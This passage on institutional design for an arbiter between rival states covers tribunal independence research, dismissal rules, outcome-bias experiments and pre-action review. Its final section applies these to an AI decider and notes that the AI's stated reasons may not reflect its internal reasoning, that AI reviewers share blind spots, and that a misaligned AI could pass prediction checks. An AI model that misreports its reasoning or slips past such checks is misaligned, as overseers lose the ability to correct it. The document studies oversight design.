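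Accountability and enforcement matter more between states than within them. A national court can rely on the police to enforce its rulings, and a legislature can correct the court's mistakes, but the world has no executive or legislature. A losing state complies only if it expects to gain more from using tribunals in future than it loses by obeying. Posner and Yoo even expect states to obey a single arbitrator more readily than a panel of three, on which each side usually names one member and those two pick the third. Either side's appointee may be outwitted or careless and accept a biased third member.

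They scored tribunals for independence, giving one point each for features such as permanence, fixed terms and the power to hear a case without the defendant's consent.

| Tribunal | Independence (0 to 5) | Full compliance with rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trade panels before the WTO, 1980–1994 | 0 | 54% |
| WTO, 1995–2000 | 5 | 73% |
| International Court of Justice, by agreement on a case or treaty | 2 | 72% |
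| International Court of Justice, general compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 40% |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 82% |

The table doesn't clearly favour dependence. Posner and Yoo set the European court aside because Europe is a political community, so its courts work more like national ones. They also note that the difference between the two trade systems could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Compliance rates can mislead too, because under a good system states may settle the easy cases and leave only the hard ones for the judges.

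Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that the three tribunals with the best combined scores for independence and effectiveness were the two main European courts and the WTO's Appellate Body, all of which Posner and Yoo had explained away. They also argue that states keep creating independent tribunals and using them more, which would be strange if such tribunals worked badly. In their view, states appoint independent judges to make their promises believable, because such judges are likely to declare a violation when one occurs. States then limit those judges through the choice of candidates, the rules on jurisdiction and professional norms, an arrangement Helfer and Slaughter call "constrained independence".

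Later events support both sides. The tribunal with the highest possible independence score lost its judges because one powerful member thought they had gone too far, as Posner and Yoo might have predicted. But 132 members want it back, so most states evidently think they gain from it. The Beagle Channel case counts against Posner and Yoo, since two states set up that tribunal for a single dispute and Argentina, the loser, still rejected its award. But the judges already had seats on a permanent court and did not need Argentina to hire them again, which weakens the example.

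Neither theory fits a decider that makes one irreversible ruling, because both rely on later cases. A dependent judge behaves well to get more work, and a state obeys an independent judge partly to protect its reputation for later bargains.

### Who may dismiss the decider

Suppose two rivals, North and South, have appointed a decider. Each would dismiss any decider that ruled against it, if it could, and would protect one that secretly served it. The table shows which deciders would keep the job under each of four rules.

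| Who can dismiss | A fair decider that rules against North | A decider secretly loyal to North | A decider secretly loyal to South |
|---|---|---|---|
| North alone | Goes | Stays | Goes |
| Either rival alone | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Only both together | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| An outside panel | Stays | Goes if discovered | Goes if discovered |

If only one of two rivals, say North, can dismiss the decider, the decider will learn not to rule against North. If either rival can dismiss it alone, it can rule safely only when North and South already agree, in which case they don't need a decider. If both must agree to dismiss it, it can rule freely, but neither rival is protected if it secretly works for the other. If it worked for South, South would never vote to remove it, however much evidence North produced.

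An expiry date doesn't solve this problem. If both rivals must agree to renew the mandate, either can end it by withholding consent until it expires. The United States did something similar to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, blocking new appointments as members' terms ran out until too few remained to hear appeals.

An outside panel looks best in the table, but somebody has to choose the panel, and an outsider could try to capture it. A mixed rule might do better. Either rival could suspend the decider for three months while the panel investigated, and only the panel could dismiss it. Suspension does fairly little harm when the decider mostly approves steps that can wait. The number of suspensions would need a limit, because two rivals that could each suspend the decider twice a year could keep it suspended all year.

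Declining to reappoint a decider removes it with less attention than dismissing it. Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *Judicial Trilemma*, argue that an international court can have at most two of three things in full: independent judges, judges who answer to states through reappointment, and published individual positions. A court of fifteen can keep individual votes secret, so its judges can seek reappointment without fear of punishment for a particular vote. This isn't possible with a sole decider, because everybody knows who made the ruling. If the argument is right, the decider's principals have to choose between independence and reappointment.

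### Judging a decider by results

A power to dismiss the decider is only as good as the judgment of whoever uses it. They can't rely on outcomes alone, because how a decision turns out doesn't always show whether it was good or reckless.

An experiment at the University of Melbourne tested how well people allow for this. In each group of three, a leader chose between two investments for everybody. One succeeded three times in four but cost the leader 250 tokens, while the other succeeded one time in four and cost only 50. The other members, who never saw the choice, estimated the chance that the leader had picked the investment more likely to succeed. They then estimated it again for the case where the investment succeeded and the case where it failed.

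Someone who is 50% confident in a leader should move to 75% after a success and to 25% after a failure. By the experiment's estimates, a typical member would move to only about 70% after a success and to about 26% after a failure. Leaders therefore got too little credit for success and about the right amount of blame for failure. Members also gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs. Someone who is 80% confident in a leader should still be 57% confident after one failure, but a typical member would fall to about 48%.

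The lack of credit came mainly from members who had chosen the cheap option when they were leaders. How the leader got the post affected people's first estimates but not how they interpreted the result. A second experiment, conducted online, found a similar pattern among people who had never acted as leader. Both analyses excluded participants who never changed their estimates or often changed them in the wrong direction. These participants made up about a quarter of the sample in the first experiment.

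Even a perfect judge learns little from a single outcome. The better option failed one time in four, so dismissing every leader after one failure would remove a quarter of those who had chosen well. A decider that expected to be dismissed this way would have another reason to refuse good steps. The outcome of an irreversible choice for humanity may also not be known for centuries. The people the decider answers to would do better to judge the evidence and reasoning it recorded before the result was known.

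### Checks before the step

Punishment works fairly well against ordinary corruption. If a bribe is worth 100 to an official and prison would be as bad for him as losing 150, an 80% chance of prison deters him, because the expected loss is 120. But a bribe for an irreversible step may come from someone who will gain enough power from that step to protect the official. If that protection cuts the chance of prison to 10%, the expected loss is only 15. Punishment also does nothing about honest mistakes, which account for all of the 16 bad approvals in 100 in the model, and it can't restore what a bad decision destroys.

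Because an irreversible step can't be undone once taken, the useful checks have to come after the ruling but before anyone acts on it. The decider could publish its reasons and wait for a fixed period, so that outsiders have the material and the time to review the case. If reviewers had a 10% chance each month of finding a fatal flaw in a bad ruling, they would have a 47% chance of finding it within six months, 72% within a year and 92% within two years.

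It is hard for a decider to publish its reasons when they include information that must stay secret. A decider that forbids the publication of a plague recipe can't explain in public exactly what makes the recipe dangerous. A few reviewers with security clearances could read the full reasons, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewers.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. Suppose any one of three reviewers can block an approval, and each independently catches a bad approval half the time. The harmful step then goes ahead only 2 times in 100. But if each reviewer also objects to one good approval in ten, the good step goes ahead only 61 times in 100, down from 84. It may be better if an objection sends the case back to the decider with a written question and blocks the step only until the decider answers.

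A waiting period can give the losing side time to look for a way out of a ruling, as the nine months allowed for the Beagle Channel award did for Argentina. A refusal should therefore take effect at once, and only approvals should have to wait. An approval could skip the wait in a real emergency, such as an approaching asteroid. Somebody other than the decider would have to confirm the emergency, because otherwise the decider could declare one whenever it wanted to avoid the wait.

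### When the principals can't follow the decider

Several of these checks weaken if the decider is an AI whose reasoning people can't follow. Hurwicz's ambitious officials behaved well because they wanted promotion, but an AI has no career, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter it. Its developer can be punished, but may understand the ruling no better than anyone else. An AI could perhaps be an intervenor, with values that rule out corruption, but principals could rely on that only if they knew its values.

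If an AI published reasons for its rulings, outsiders could check the facts it cited. But those reasons would be poor evidence of why it ruled as it did, since Anthropic found signs that what its models say about their own beliefs may not match what happens inside them.

Human reviewers might need help from other AI systems, which tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose no available AI can detect half of the decider's errors, and each of three AI reviewers independently catches half of the rest. Together they would catch about 44% of all the errors, compared with about 88% without the shared blind spots. Adding more reviewers could never catch more than half.

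A waiting period would be more useful if the AI had to make predictions that people could check. Before the wait began, it would state what certain measurements would show by the end, and the approval would lapse if the predictions were wrong. People could check them without understanding the AI's reasoning. This would test the AI's knowledge but not its aims, because an AI with the wrong aims could still predict the measurements correctly.

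Physical barriers require even less understanding. Like the spikes in Hurwicz's car park, a lock on a launch site could stay shut until the waiting period was over and officials from both rivals had turned their keys. The AI could make rulings but not carry them out itself. The officials would still have to decide what to do when the AI approved a launch for reasons they couldn't understand. If they always refused, humanity would lose the superior judgment that was the reason for appointing an AI. If they always turned their keys, the lock would only protect against an AI that tried to launch without asking them.
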